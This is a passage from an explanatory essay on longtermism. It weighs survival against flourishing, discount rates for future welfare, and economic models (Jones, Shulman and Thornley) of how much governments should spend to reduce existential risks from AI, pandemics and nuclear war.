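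Giving some credence to each view doesn't settle the question. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a view without limits and 0.8 on two views with limits. With equal credence in all three, the average is about 0.53, so survivors who reached that utopia would already have more than half of all possible value. But this average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the difference is larger on the view without limits, which makes the utopia look much worse. They call such comparisons "very thorny" and draw no strong conclusion.

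### Can later people correct our mistakes?

If future people will be wiser than we are, we may do best to help humanity survive and let them improve things. One reader in the discussion argued that the people of the far future should judge its value for themselves, since they will understand themselves much better than we understand them. The reader added that their close ancestors will have steered towards the world they live in.

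MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some failures leave nobody able to complain. Oppressed groups have won rights by protesting and organising, but chickens can't do this, and neither can people who never come to exist. A society could even design conscious programs that enjoy serving it and never object. Its members might all be content and so have little reason to look for mistakes.

Correction also requires that later people can still change things. In the past, rulers died, their successors had other ideas, and new technologies or foreign rivals upset their plans. MacAskill thinks all of this could change within our lifetimes. Leaders might live indefinitely, or build AI systems that enforce their laws after they are gone. A single dominant power would have no rivals, and a civilisation that had discovered nearly everything would face few surprises. Despite its past upheavals, history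 could therefore settle into a state that later people cannot change.

He uses the same argument against the common objection that any improvement we make now will fade over time, so that only extinction has permanent effects. He expects about a third of the uncertainty about the value of the future (measured as variance) to be resolved this century, mostly by events other than extinction or an AI takeover. He also points out that an AI takeover would probably not leave the universe empty, because the AI systems would build their own civilisation. Anyone who calls this a disaster for the long-run future is judging that the AI civilisation would be worse than ours, so they can't also dismiss all predictions about the quality of distant futures as hopeless.

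This shows that the objection doesn't apply to every improvement, but not that any particular improvement would last. In MacAskill's example, a one-point rise in F is worth eight times as much as a one-point rise in S. If the rise in F has less than a one in eight chance of lasting, and otherwise has no long-run value, the rise in S is worth more. A five-year law on AI ownership might easily fall below that threshold, while a founding treaty for space settlement might not. We would also have to know which treaty was better, because a bad one could last just as long.

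There is also a case for waiting, because people with very advanced AI may solve these problems far more easily than we can. Forethought accepts that such considerations often greatly reduce the value of working on them now. But some decisions will come early, and the expected value of this work can be very high even after a 90% reduction. This favours work that keeps options open over work that tries to settle the details of a good society. MacAskill aims for a state he calls "viatopia", in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can thrive, and people make large decisions after careful reflection. On this point, advocates of flourishing and advocates of later correction want much the same thing.

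### When survival is unlikely

MacAskill says in his announcement that his argument fails for readers who think catastrophe is very likely. That concedes too much, because the argument depends on whether S is larger than F. Suppose S is only 1% and F is 0.01%. Ending all the risk would make the future 100 times as valuable, while perfecting the surviving future would make it 10,000 times as valuable. A pessimist about survival could therefore still choose to work on flourishing, if some programme could raise F more than a hundredfold.

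Finding such a programme would be very hard. If survival is unlikely, humanity will survive only if something surprising happens. A war might destroy computer chip factories, a dictatorship might halt AI research, or governments might suddenly learn to cooperate. Work on flourishing helps only in these unusual worlds, and we can learn little about them from today's trends.

The surviving worlds would also differ greatly. Giving governments more power over AI, for example, could help if humanity survives through wise cooperation but do lasting harm if it survives under a dictator. If the programme raised F by two points in half of the surviving worlds and lowered it by two points in the other half, its average effect on F would be zero. Whatever event saved humanity might also destroy the laws and institutions the programme had created.

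These difficulties don't arise in every case. If survival depended on, say, a single experiment with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, the surviving worlds would otherwise be ordinary, and we could plan for them as usual. But most reasons for expecting catastrophe are about how governments and companies normally behave, so survival would probably mean they had behaved very differently. For most pessimists, reducing the risk is the better choice, unless they know a way to improve the future that would work in many different surviving worlds.

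### When the surviving future may be bad

The argument that survival is the precondition for everything good depends on F being above zero, as MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge. If F is negative, raising S makes the expected future worse. At an F of −10%, for example, a one-point rise in S loses 0.1 points of value. Improving the future is still worthwhile, because raising F from −10% to zero gains eight points when S is 80%, and raising it above zero makes survival valuable.

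F can be negative even if most futures are good. Suppose that 95% of surviving futures are worth 10% of the best feasible one, and that the other 5% contain vast suffering. The average falls to zero if the bad futures are 1.9 times as bad as the best is good. On some moral views, the worst futures could be far worse than that. On one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustrative views, the worst feasible future is worth −10,000 on a scale where the best is worth 1, so a one in 100,000 chance of it would cancel an expected value of 10%.

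People who fear this outcome often start with animals. A reader in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* argued that most wild animals plausibly have bad lives, and that they greatly outnumber us, so the world may already contain more bad than good. The same reader worried that people might create enormous numbers of conscious computer programs to use, without knowing whether the programs suffer. Factory farming makes this easy to believe, since billions of animals suffer there although hardly anyone wants them to.

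Groups in conflict could cause suffering on purpose. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them to extract concessions from someone who does. If 1% of all resources went into carrying out the worst threats, and suffering counted as much as happiness, the future would lose 2% of its value. If suffering counted a hundred times as much, the future would be worse than nothing.

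MacAskill takes these dangers seriously but thinks the future will probably be good on balance. He estimates that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. With that weighting, threats that used 1% of resources would still leave about 89% to 95% of the value. If people used all their resources to create either happiness or equally intense suffering, the total would be negative only when more than about 9% to 20% of those resources went to suffering. He expects future people to miss opportunities for good much more often than they create something bad. If most people cared little about conscious programs, a minority who did care might be able to pay for the programs to be treated better, provided this was cheap.

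He also gives wild animals little weight in the long run. The Sun produces about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so conscious programs elsewhere in the solar system could outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one. This resolves the worry about animals, but it makes the outcome depend even more on how those programs fare, and nobody has good evidence about that.

Even someone who expects a bad future has no simple case for welcoming extinction. A pandemic that killed every human could leave wild animals in the same condition as before, and another species or an alien civilisation might later cause just as much suffering. A bad human future should therefore be compared with whatever would follow extinction, which may not be an empty universe. Extinction would also kill everyone now alive, so on a person-affecting view the case for preventing it doesn't depend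 on whether the distant future would be good or bad.

Doubt about whether F is positive strengthens the case for trying to improve it, because a real improvement helps whether the future would otherwise be good or bad. MacAskill agreed with a reader who argued this, but another reader noted that few specific measures are sure to be improvements. For example, giving conscious programs legal rights might protect them from abuse, but it could also give them control of the world if they soon outnumbered humans. MacAskill suspects that preventing vast suffering is generally a lower priority than making good futures better, partly because researchers have struggled to find ways to prevent it, but he is far from certain.

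## How much should later centuries be discounted?

The values of survival calculated so far give a good year of life in 2500 the same weight as one today, apart from the risk that nobody will be alive then. Governments rarely plan this way. When the British Treasury compares public projects, it discounts later benefits by 3.5% a year, and by less after the first thirty years, as Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) explains. At a steady 3.5%, £1 million of benefits a century from now would be worth about £32,000 today. The rate declines partly because the right rate is uncertain, and averaging over the possible rates gives the lowest the most weight in the long run, as it does with unknown hazard rates.

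### The three parts of a discount rate

The Treasury's formula has three parts:

r = δ + L + μg.

- r is the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which a benefit loses weight as it moves into the future.
- δ is pure time preference.
- L is an allowance for the risk that a catastrophe will leave nobody to benefit, or wipe out the benefit itself.
- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

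If δ is 0.5%, L is 1%, μ is 1 and g is 2%, the rate is 3.5%. Economists usually write η instead of μ and combine L with δ. This gives the Ramsey formula, named after Frank Ramsey, who worked on it in 1928:

r = δ + ηg.

(The growth model above used γ for η, and δ for the hazard rate.) Combining the two terms is convenient but confusing, because someone with a δ of 1% might care less about later people, or might care just as much but doubt that they will exist.

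The growth term is the least controversial in principle. If η is 1, an extra £100 does half as much good for someone twice as rich. At 2% growth, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich as we are, so £100 will do them about a seventh as much good. If η is 2, it will do them about a fiftieth as much. This is a good reason not to make poor people pay for projects, such as motorways, that will benefit their rich descendants. But if a disaster left later people poorer than us, g would be negative, and an extra £100 would do them more good than it would do us. Stern (2014) argues in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change* that economists have made serious errors with discounting, partly because they paid too little attention to how large the damage could be.

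The growth term applies to money and goods, not directly to lives or welfare. A broken leg hurts a rich person as much as a poor one, and an extra year of good life is as valuable for either. Putting a price on pain or years of life can hide this, because the price rises with wealth. If η is 1, someone seven times as rich will pay seven times as much to avoid the same pain, which exactly cancels the growth term. An analyst who discounts for growth but leaves out this increase treats future people's pain as less important because they are richer.

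In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh similarly accepts discount rates of 3% to 5% for comparing streams of income, but not for the survival of future generations. At 5% a year, one life today would outweigh 8 billion lives in 500 years, just as Christopher Columbus's life would have outweighed the lives of everyone now alive.

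### What different rates do to the future

For welfare, then, only the first two parts of the formula matter. At a rate of δ a year, the weight of an equal amount of welfare t years from now is

1 ÷ (1 + δ)ᵗ.

The last column of the table adds up all the years after the 500th, assuming that welfare continues forever at today's level.

| Rate per year | In 50 years | In 100 years | In 500 years | All years after the 500th, in present years |
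|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 607 years |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% | 8 months |
| 3% | 23% | 5% | 0.00004% | 7 minutes |

At an annual discount rate of 3%, a year 500 years from now has about 4 ten-millionths of the weight of this year. Even if every year after that were a million times as good as this one, together they would be worth only about thirteen present years. If every future year were as good as this one, the whole future would be worth about 33 present years, so cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth about four months.

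Discounting is enough to reverse the government's choice between pandemic defences and saving 200,000 lives from malaria, hunger and other threats. Without discounting, the defences did ten times as much good when every thirty-year period carried a 2% risk. At a discount rate of 3%, saving the 200,000 people is worth 5.5 million present years of life, and the defences are worth at most 2.7 million. Even at 1%, saving them is worth slightly more, at 9 million years compared with at most 8 million for the defences.

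Pure time preference can matter far more than the disputes about risk. Thorstad's pessimistic hazard rate of 20% per century is equivalent to a discount rate of 0.22% a year. A pure time preference of 3% a year reduces the value of the future as much as a 95% chance of extinction in every century would.

Discounting also differs from a person-affecting view. At an annual discount rate of 3%, a child born next year counts almost as much as one born today, while a child born in 2500 counts for almost nothing. On a person-affecting view, neither future child counts, because neither exists yet.

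### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey thought that giving later enjoyments less weight was ethically indefensible, and blamed it on a weak imagination. Parfit gave the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where a child cuts herself on it a century later. Thinking her injury matters less because of the delay would be as strange as thinking it matters less because it happened a thousand miles away.

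Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* quotes at length the philosopher Simon Caney, who rejects pure time preference by appealing to entitlements. Caney argues that the date of a person's birth doesn't make her more deserving or her needs less pressing. Neither he nor John Rawls, who also rejected pure time preference, was a utilitarian. This counts against the economist William Nordhaus, who dismissed the Stern Review's rejection of pure time preference as a product of the British utilitarian tradition.

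The Stern Review, a report on climate change that Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006, set δ at 0.1% a year, solely to account for the risk of extinction. As *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out, this implies only about a 90% chance that humanity will survive a century. Stern's rate is close to Ord's one in six, which comes to about 0.18% a year. Nordhaus used 1.5%. Welfare a century from now gets 90% of the weight of present welfare at Stern's rate and 23% at Nordhaus's. For welfare 500 years from now, the weights are 61% and one part in 1,710. According to Mogensen, most of the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus about how fast to cut emissions came from such choices, including that of η.

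Stern's 0.1% rate is a guess about extinction risk, so someone who thinks the risk is higher can use a higher rate and still care equally about all generations. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, also defends a positive rate on grounds of risk, to account for outcomes that an economic model leaves out. That may well justify a rate above 0.1%. But it justifies discounting only to the extent that such outcomes are likely, and only if the analyst hasn't already counted them elsewhere. The earlier models multiply each century's value by the chance of reaching it, so discounting for extinction as well would count the same risk twice.

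### What people actually do

People prefer good things sooner. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an analysis of many experiments in which the average discount rate was about 33% a year. Models of whole economies use a rate closer to 5%. Some economists think a government should start from its citizens' actual preferences, not from a philosopher's opinion of what those preferences should be.

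At 33%, anything ten years away keeps only 6% of its weight, and no one plans a school system at that rate. A more serious problem is that these choices mostly concern one person's own present and future. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) explains why this matters. If the aim is to give people what they want, a person's impatience may deserve some weight, just as her attachment to a basketball team does, even if neither has a deeper justification. Across generations, one person's impatience would be a reason to give less to someone else. Market interest rates have the same limitation, since people who don't exist yet can't lend or borrow.

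### Would a zero rate demand too much?

A more practical argument for pure time preference is that a rate of zero would require intolerable sacrifices. If investment keeps producing returns, a small gain for every later generation will eventually add up to more than any sacrifice by ours. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that the present generation would have to save at least two-thirds of its income, which he found unacceptable.

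A simple model shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose capital always earns a return R. The share of income that society should save is then

(1 − δ/R) ÷ η.

With no pure time preference (δ = 0) and an η of 1.5, the optimal saving rate is two-thirds. If R is 5%, raising δ to Nordhaus's 1.5% lowers the rate only to 47%. Leaving δ at zero and raising η to 3 lowers it to a third, because extra consumption then does much less good for rich descendants. Raising η is therefore another way to avoid extreme saving, and in this case it has a larger effect than adding pure time preference. Mogensen, following the philosopher Hilary Greaves, mentions this option and adds that different assumptions about technical progress could also reduce the sacrifice.

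But raising η doesn't help much when the sacrifice would prevent extinction, because people's lives are at stake and not just their extra consumption. Parfit had a more general answer. If morality can't require one generation to give up so much, we should say that there is a limit to the sacrifice, rather than pretend that later suffering matters less. A limit would still leave us a reason to prevent distant harms when that takes little sacrifice, whereas a high discount rate would lead us to ignore many of them even if preventing them took almost none.

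### Partiality between generations

Mogensen thinks philosophers have been too quick to reject pure time preference. He cares more about his wife than about a stranger without believing the stranger has lower moral status. In the same way, people might be justified in caring most about their children, less about their grandchildren, and less still about each later generation. A person's date of birth would matter only as a rough guide to how closely they are related to us.

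Parfit raised two objections to discounting on these grounds. The first was that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen replies with the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Many people who would divert it towards a stranger think it would be wrong to divert it towards their own child, so relationships seem to matter even when we inflict grave harm.

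Parfit's second objection was that the discount couldn't keep growing forever. Partiality gives relatives extra weight on top of what we owe everyone, so our most distant descendants should never count for less than strangers do now. Mogensen accepts this, so the yearly discount rate has to fall towards zero. Some economists would call a plan based on a falling rate inconsistent, because later generations will predictably want to change it. He answers that a society, unlike an individual, consists of different people at different times, who have different children to care about.

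Discounting at 1.5% a year for 500 years would be acceptable only if we also valued one of our own people more than 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen considers this excessive loyalty to one's own clan, and suggests that the weight given to a future person should never fall below about one in 500.

A further difficulty is that most future people won't be any particular person's descendants. A Norwegian may have no special tie to a Bangladeshi alive today or to one born in 2200, and so no reason to favour the first over the second. Mogensen tries to solve this by asking what humanity should do collectively. Suppose two mothers can rescue two of three drowning people, but only if they cooperate. The three are each mother's child and a stranger. Neither mother has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they clearly have most reason to save the two children. Similarly,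 the present generation as a whole may have a special reason to care about the next one, because it consists of their children.

He leaves open who belongs to this world community and how a group comes to have such reasons. He also thinks that much of our partiality is permitted but not required. A parent may buy her child an expensive present instead of helping poor children abroad, but she doesn't have to. So partiality may allow a government to favour the next few generations, but it doesn't require the government to discount as steeply as it is allowed to.

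This is probably the best argument for pure time preference, but it doesn't make the distant future negligible. If each future life counted 1/500 as much as a present one, Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives would still count as much as 20 trillion present lives, or 2,500 times the number of people alive today. Mogensen himself concludes that present people may have to bear very large costs.

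### Does fear of extinction make people less willing to prevent it?

The risk of death is a reason for impatience even without any pure time preference. In Growiec and Prettner's model, every person has the same chance m of dying in each period, humanity has a chance M of going extinct, and births increase the population by a fraction b. The discount factor, which is the weight of next period's welfare relative to this period's, depends on whose welfare a person cares about.

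- A selfish person uses (1 − M)(1 − m), since it makes no difference to her whether she dies alone or with everyone else.
- Someone who cares equally about every member of her family uses (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). If births exactly replace deaths, the last two factors cancel, leaving 1 − M.
- If people care about relatives in proportion to the genes they share, births make up for only some of the deaths. With a constant population, the factor is (1 − M)(1 − m)¹⁻ᵅ, where α lies between 0 and 1.

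If a mother dies young, her children may still benefit from what she saved, but extinction leaves nobody to inherit anything. The table applies these formulas to a 1.25% annual risk of death, which implies an average lifespan of about eighty years. α is one half in the genetic case.

| Whose welfare counts | Discount rate if extinction risk is 0.1% a year | If it is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One's own | 1.3% | 2.2% |
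| Relatives', by shared genes | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| The whole family's, at constant size | 0.1% | 1% |

The extra risk adds about 0.9 percentage points in every row, but it multiplies the altruist's discount rate by ten. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will care less about the future, and so will have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. They call this a paradox, since people who deny the risk see nothing to prevent, while those who accept it become more impatient. The only exception they allow is when people believe the investment will lower the risk.

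That is a very large exception, because lowering the risk is the purpose of prevention. The model keeps M constant, so it needs a small extension to cover investments that change M. If welfare stays at today's level, the whole future is worth about 1/(δ + M) years, where δ is pure time preference and M is now a yearly risk. The next table shows how the value of several investments changes when people raise their estimate of M from 0.1% to 1% a year.

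| What the money buys | With no pure time preference | With 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit in 50 years, with no effect on the risk | keeps 61% of its value instead of 95% | keeps 37% instead of 58% |
| A cut of 0.01 percentage points in this year's risk | falls from 37 days to 4 | falls from 3 days to 2 |
| A 10% relative cut in this year's risk | stays at 37 days | rises from 3 days to 18 |
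| A 10% relative cut in every year's risk | falls from 111 years to 11 | rises from 10 months to 2.6 years |
| A 10% relative cut in this year's risk, if later risk stays at 0.1% | rises from 37 days to 1 year | rises from 3 days to 33 |

The paradox clearly holds in the first row, because sea walls, pensions and basic research are worth less if there may be nobody left to use them. It also holds when spending reduces risk by a fixed number of percentage points and the higher risk lasts forever, which is Thorstad's result.

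With no pure time preference, a relative cut in this year's risk keeps its value when M rises, as in the simple model. Someone who discounts at 1% a year already gives the distant future little weight. When M rises to 1%, her total rate goes from 1.1% to 2%, and the future loses a little under half its value. But the same relative cut now removes ten times as much risk, which more than makes up for this loss, so acknowledging the danger makes her more willing to pay for prevention. Someone who also expects the danger to pass soon, as in the last row, has far more reason to act, even with no pure time preference.

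Some prevention is slow, however. If a programme takes fifty years to work and the risk is 1% a year in the meantime, humanity has only a 61% chance of surviving to benefit. Training more biologists might have this problem, but closing an unsafe laboratory would not.

A government can also create the paradox through its accounting. If it treats L as a fixed part of its discount rate, a higher risk lowers the value of every project, including those that would reduce L. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture avoids this by giving survival its own term in the welfare formula. The government can then count a higher chance of survival as a benefit of a policy, whether the policy restrains dangerous technology or strengthens defences against it.

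Growiec and Prettner suspect that people will overcome their impatience only if they are convinced that a particular measure would work. If so, warnings about extinction could backfire when they come without a credible plan for preventing it.

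## How much is it worth spending on near-term risk if only present people count?

Extinction would kill everyone alive, so even people who give no weight to future generations have a reason to pay to prevent it. Governments already put a price on smaller dangers, such as unsafe roads, and the same method gives a first estimate of how much present people should be willing to pay.

### The value of a statistical life

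Suppose 10,000 people each face a one in 10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, which would save one life on average. This total is called the value of a statistical life. It adds up what many people would pay for small reductions in risk, so it isn't a price at which anyone would agree to die.

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing what they spend on bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million in 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

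Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at about $10 million when considering the danger from AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% of that, or $100,000 per person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. The sum is so large because someone who dies loses the rest of their life, perhaps forty years or more. If the danger will come within ten or twenty years, people could spread the payment over that time, at 5% to 10% of their income each year. This assumes that the money removes the whole risk.

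Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP to limit the disease. He admits that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

### Jones's model

To allow for spending that only partly works, Jones imagines a planner who divides income y between consumption c and safety x. The catastrophe, if it happens, comes once, at the end of a dangerous period of T years. The planner maximises

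u(c) + (1 − r(x)) × β × L,

where u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, r(x) is the risk that remains after spending x, L is the value to present people of the rest of their lives, and β discounts that value by about 1% a year. The planner keeps adding to the safety budget until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the extra chance of survival that the dollar would buy.

The best share of income to spend, s, then depends on three factors:

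s ÷ (1 − s) = responsiveness of the risk × size of the risk × value of life.

Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first guesses that it is at least 0.01, that the risk is 1%, and that a life is worth 180 years of average consumption. The product is 1.8%. In slides from July 2025, Jones uses ten times the responsiveness and a tenth of the risk, which again gives 1.8%. The matching results are not evidence for the figure, because nobody has measured the responsiveness or the risk.

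For the full calculation, let r₀ be the risk if nobody spends anything, φ the share of it that money could ever remove, and ξ the fraction of that share that a whole year's GDP would remove. After T years of spending, the remaining risk is

r₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ˢᵀ].

In Jones's baseline, r₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when he changes one assumption at a time.

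| Assumption changed | Recommended share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
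| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

When spending is more effective, the budget can be smaller because the planner gets most of the result sooner. A longer dangerous period also lowers the share spent each year, since there are more years in which to spend.

Sometimes the best budget is zero. In the model this happens when, roughly,

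ξ × T × WTP < 1.

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the value, in years of GDP, of removing all of the removable risk. In the baseline, the years people would have left after the dangerous period are worth about 120 years of consumption, so removing half of a 1% risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and the planner spends a lot. If the money could remove only a fifth as much risk, the left-hand side would be 0.6 and the planner would spend nothing.

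Since all these settings are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing each setting at random from a range in which every value was equally likely. The risk without spending varied from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and ξ from 0% to 99%. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the dangerous period from five to twenty years. He then repeated this twice, once counting a future generation as large as the present one, and once allowing risks of up to 10%.

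| Version | Average share of GDP | Runs with no spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation also counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Present people only, risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The last column gives the share of Jones's assumed cases in which spending 1% of GDP would be right, not the probability that it would be. Still, he concludes that even a selfish society should spend far more than it does.

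### Are these budgets too large?

The recommended shares look too large for the model's own assumptions. Jones explains in slides from August 2025 that, in the baseline, spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 a person, so people who care only about themselves should refuse to spend that much. Yet under the model, they should spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, or more than a year and a half of GDP in total.

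The cause seems to be a mismatch in units. The risk formula includes the effect of T years of spending, but the planner's sum, which measures the value of life in years, includes only one year of lost consumption. If the loss is counted in every year, the condition for spending nothing becomes roughly ξ × WTP < 1. In the baseline, the left-hand side is then 0.3 instead of 3, so the best budget for present people is zero.

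This correction makes the result depend much more on the size of the risk and on who counts. With the other baseline settings unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile for present people only when the risk reaches a little over 2%. At 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the best budget is 8% or 9% of GDP a year. If the risk is 1% but one future generation also counts, the best budget is about 5% of GDP a year. In the simulation, well over a third of cases would have no spending.

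Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even on very low estimates of the risk. But their planner plans over an infinite future, so the result doesn't measure what people would pay for their own sake.

Smaller budgets are easier to defend. The same correction reduces Jones's rough figure of 1.8% of GDP a year to about 0.2%, which is still around $55 billion in the United States. Shulman and Thornley, using an estimate for 2020, put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year. So Jones may be right that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", as he said in an interview with Gilson (2026).

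Some safety projects may be worth funding even though the optimal budget in the corrected baseline is zero. In Jones's formula, the first $100 billion cuts risk by about 0.001 percentage points and is only slightly more effective than the next $100 billion. In reality, the first few measures might be cheap and cut risk by much more than that. Whether such measures exist matters more to present people than the share of GDP an ideal planner would spend.

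### A programme for governments

Shulman and Thornley start from a list of such measures and ask whether the US government should pay for them under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a programme passes if its benefits exceed its costs.

They count any event that kills at least 5 billion people as a global catastrophe. For the next hundred years, they use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, together with his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

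1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 17%,

or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since each catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of under 9 billion, an American's own risk comes to about 1% per decade, after allowing for people who would die of something else first. That is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

This figure is less reliable than it looks. Ord's 10% estimate for AI includes catastrophes that would leave billions of people alive, and Shulman and Thornley accept that the risk may be lower this decade than in later ones.

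Their proposed programme would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they price add up to about $320 billion:

- about $176 billion for pandemic defences, such as prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and safer laboratories
- about $122 billion for a network that would search waterways and wastewater for new pathogens
- up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk
- up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance
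- less than $1 billion for strengthening the treaty against biological weapons.

Over 90% of this would go on defence against pandemics, although AI is the largest risk in the estimates they use.

They expect the programme to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. To make this plausible, they ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours that differ only in what we are unsure about. The programme would have to prevent a catastrophe in just one of every thousand worlds.

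A cut of that size would save an expected 181,500 American lives. Shulman and Thornley value each at only $7 million, and assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets all the benefits ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefits are worth

181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

About 80% of this, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the programme is worth its cost even if only they count. Shulman and Thornley think it more reasonable to assume a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%. On those assumptions, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

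### How much depends on the guess about effectiveness?

The argument depends heavily on the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Jones's baseline gives a reduction less than one-twentieth as large for the same money. Neither figure comes from a measured effect. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the programme's benefits to Americans alive today equal its cost if it reduces the risk by about 0.08 percentage points. If a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, a reduction of about 0.03 points is enough.

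The size of the risk also matters, but only indirectly, because it affects how achievable a given cut is. If the risk is 1.85% per decade, a cut of 0.1 percentage points removes about a twentieth of it, which seems achievable. If the risk is a tenth as high, the programme would have to remove more than half of it to make the same cut.

Most of the programme can also be justified without relying on forecasts of unprecedented disasters. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, an annual risk of about 1%. Reducing this to 0.8% would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. The size of that reduction is still a guess, but the risk estimate is based on past pandemics. There is no comparable record for AI safety, although it is a small share of the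 budget.

A programme can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best way to help people now alive. Spending $400 billion to save 181,500 American lives costs about $2.2 million a life, well below what the government usually pays. If we count the expected 5 million people the programme could save worldwide, the cost falls to $80,000 a life. But bed nets, vaccines and food cost only $5,000 a life in the example of the government with $1 billion. So a government that values all present people equally could accept Shulman and Thornley's calculations and still prefer to fund those. A government that puts its own citizens first has a much stronger reason to fund pandemic defences, because they protect its citizens directly.

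### Is everyone's death the sum of individual deaths?

Americans reveal the value of a statistical life when they buy smoke alarms or take risky jobs. The dangers in these choices are small, and if they die, nearly everyone else will live on. The danger of extinction is larger, and it would leave no one alive.

People may pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 risk of death, which values a life at $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 10% risk would be worth $1 million, which most people don't have. Jones's model partly allows for this limit, because giving up consumption hurts more the less people have left. The limit matters less for Shulman and Thornley's programme, which would reduce each person's risk by only about one in 1,800.

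In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari doubts whether society should treat human extinction as simply the death of every individual. Extinction could matter more or less to people than those deaths counted separately. Someone might pay extra to prevent the death of her children and the end of everything she has worked for, even if she cares nothing about people not yet born. Or she might find it less terrible to die with everyone else than to leave a grieving family behind. Shulman and Thornley suggest that people should pay more to avoid dying in a pandemic or a nuclear winter than in a car accident, much as some agencies recommend a higher value for avoiding death from cancer, but that adjustment reflects how people die rather than whether anyone survives.

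Actual spending on asteroid defence suggests a much lower value per life. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) estimates that the United States has halved its risk of devastation by asteroids for about $3 billion. Over ten years this cuts the risk by about 12 in a million. With 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,080 lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each, compared with Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million for the same ten-year horizon.

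Chevalier's figure is probably too low, because about 40% of the risk she counts comes from asteroids that could destroy a city but not the whole country. Leaving those out raises her figure to about $1.2 million, still far below the usual one.

Low spending is only weak evidence that people care less about extinction than about ordinary deaths. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults said that asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA. Voters may find it hard to judge whether a budget is adequate when the risk is a few in a million, and each country can leave the work to others. Chevalier expects both problems to be worse for AI, where the probability is subjective and a country that slows down may lose business to one that doesn't. Low spending is, however, good evidence that governments won't spend these sums merely because an economist's model supports it.

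Lashkari also points out that most proposals for making AI safer would change how fast companies develop it. So a planner can't choose the safety budget separately from the pace of development, as Jones's planner does, because making AI safer would also mean losing some of whatever benefits AI would have brought.

### Does longtermism ask for too much?

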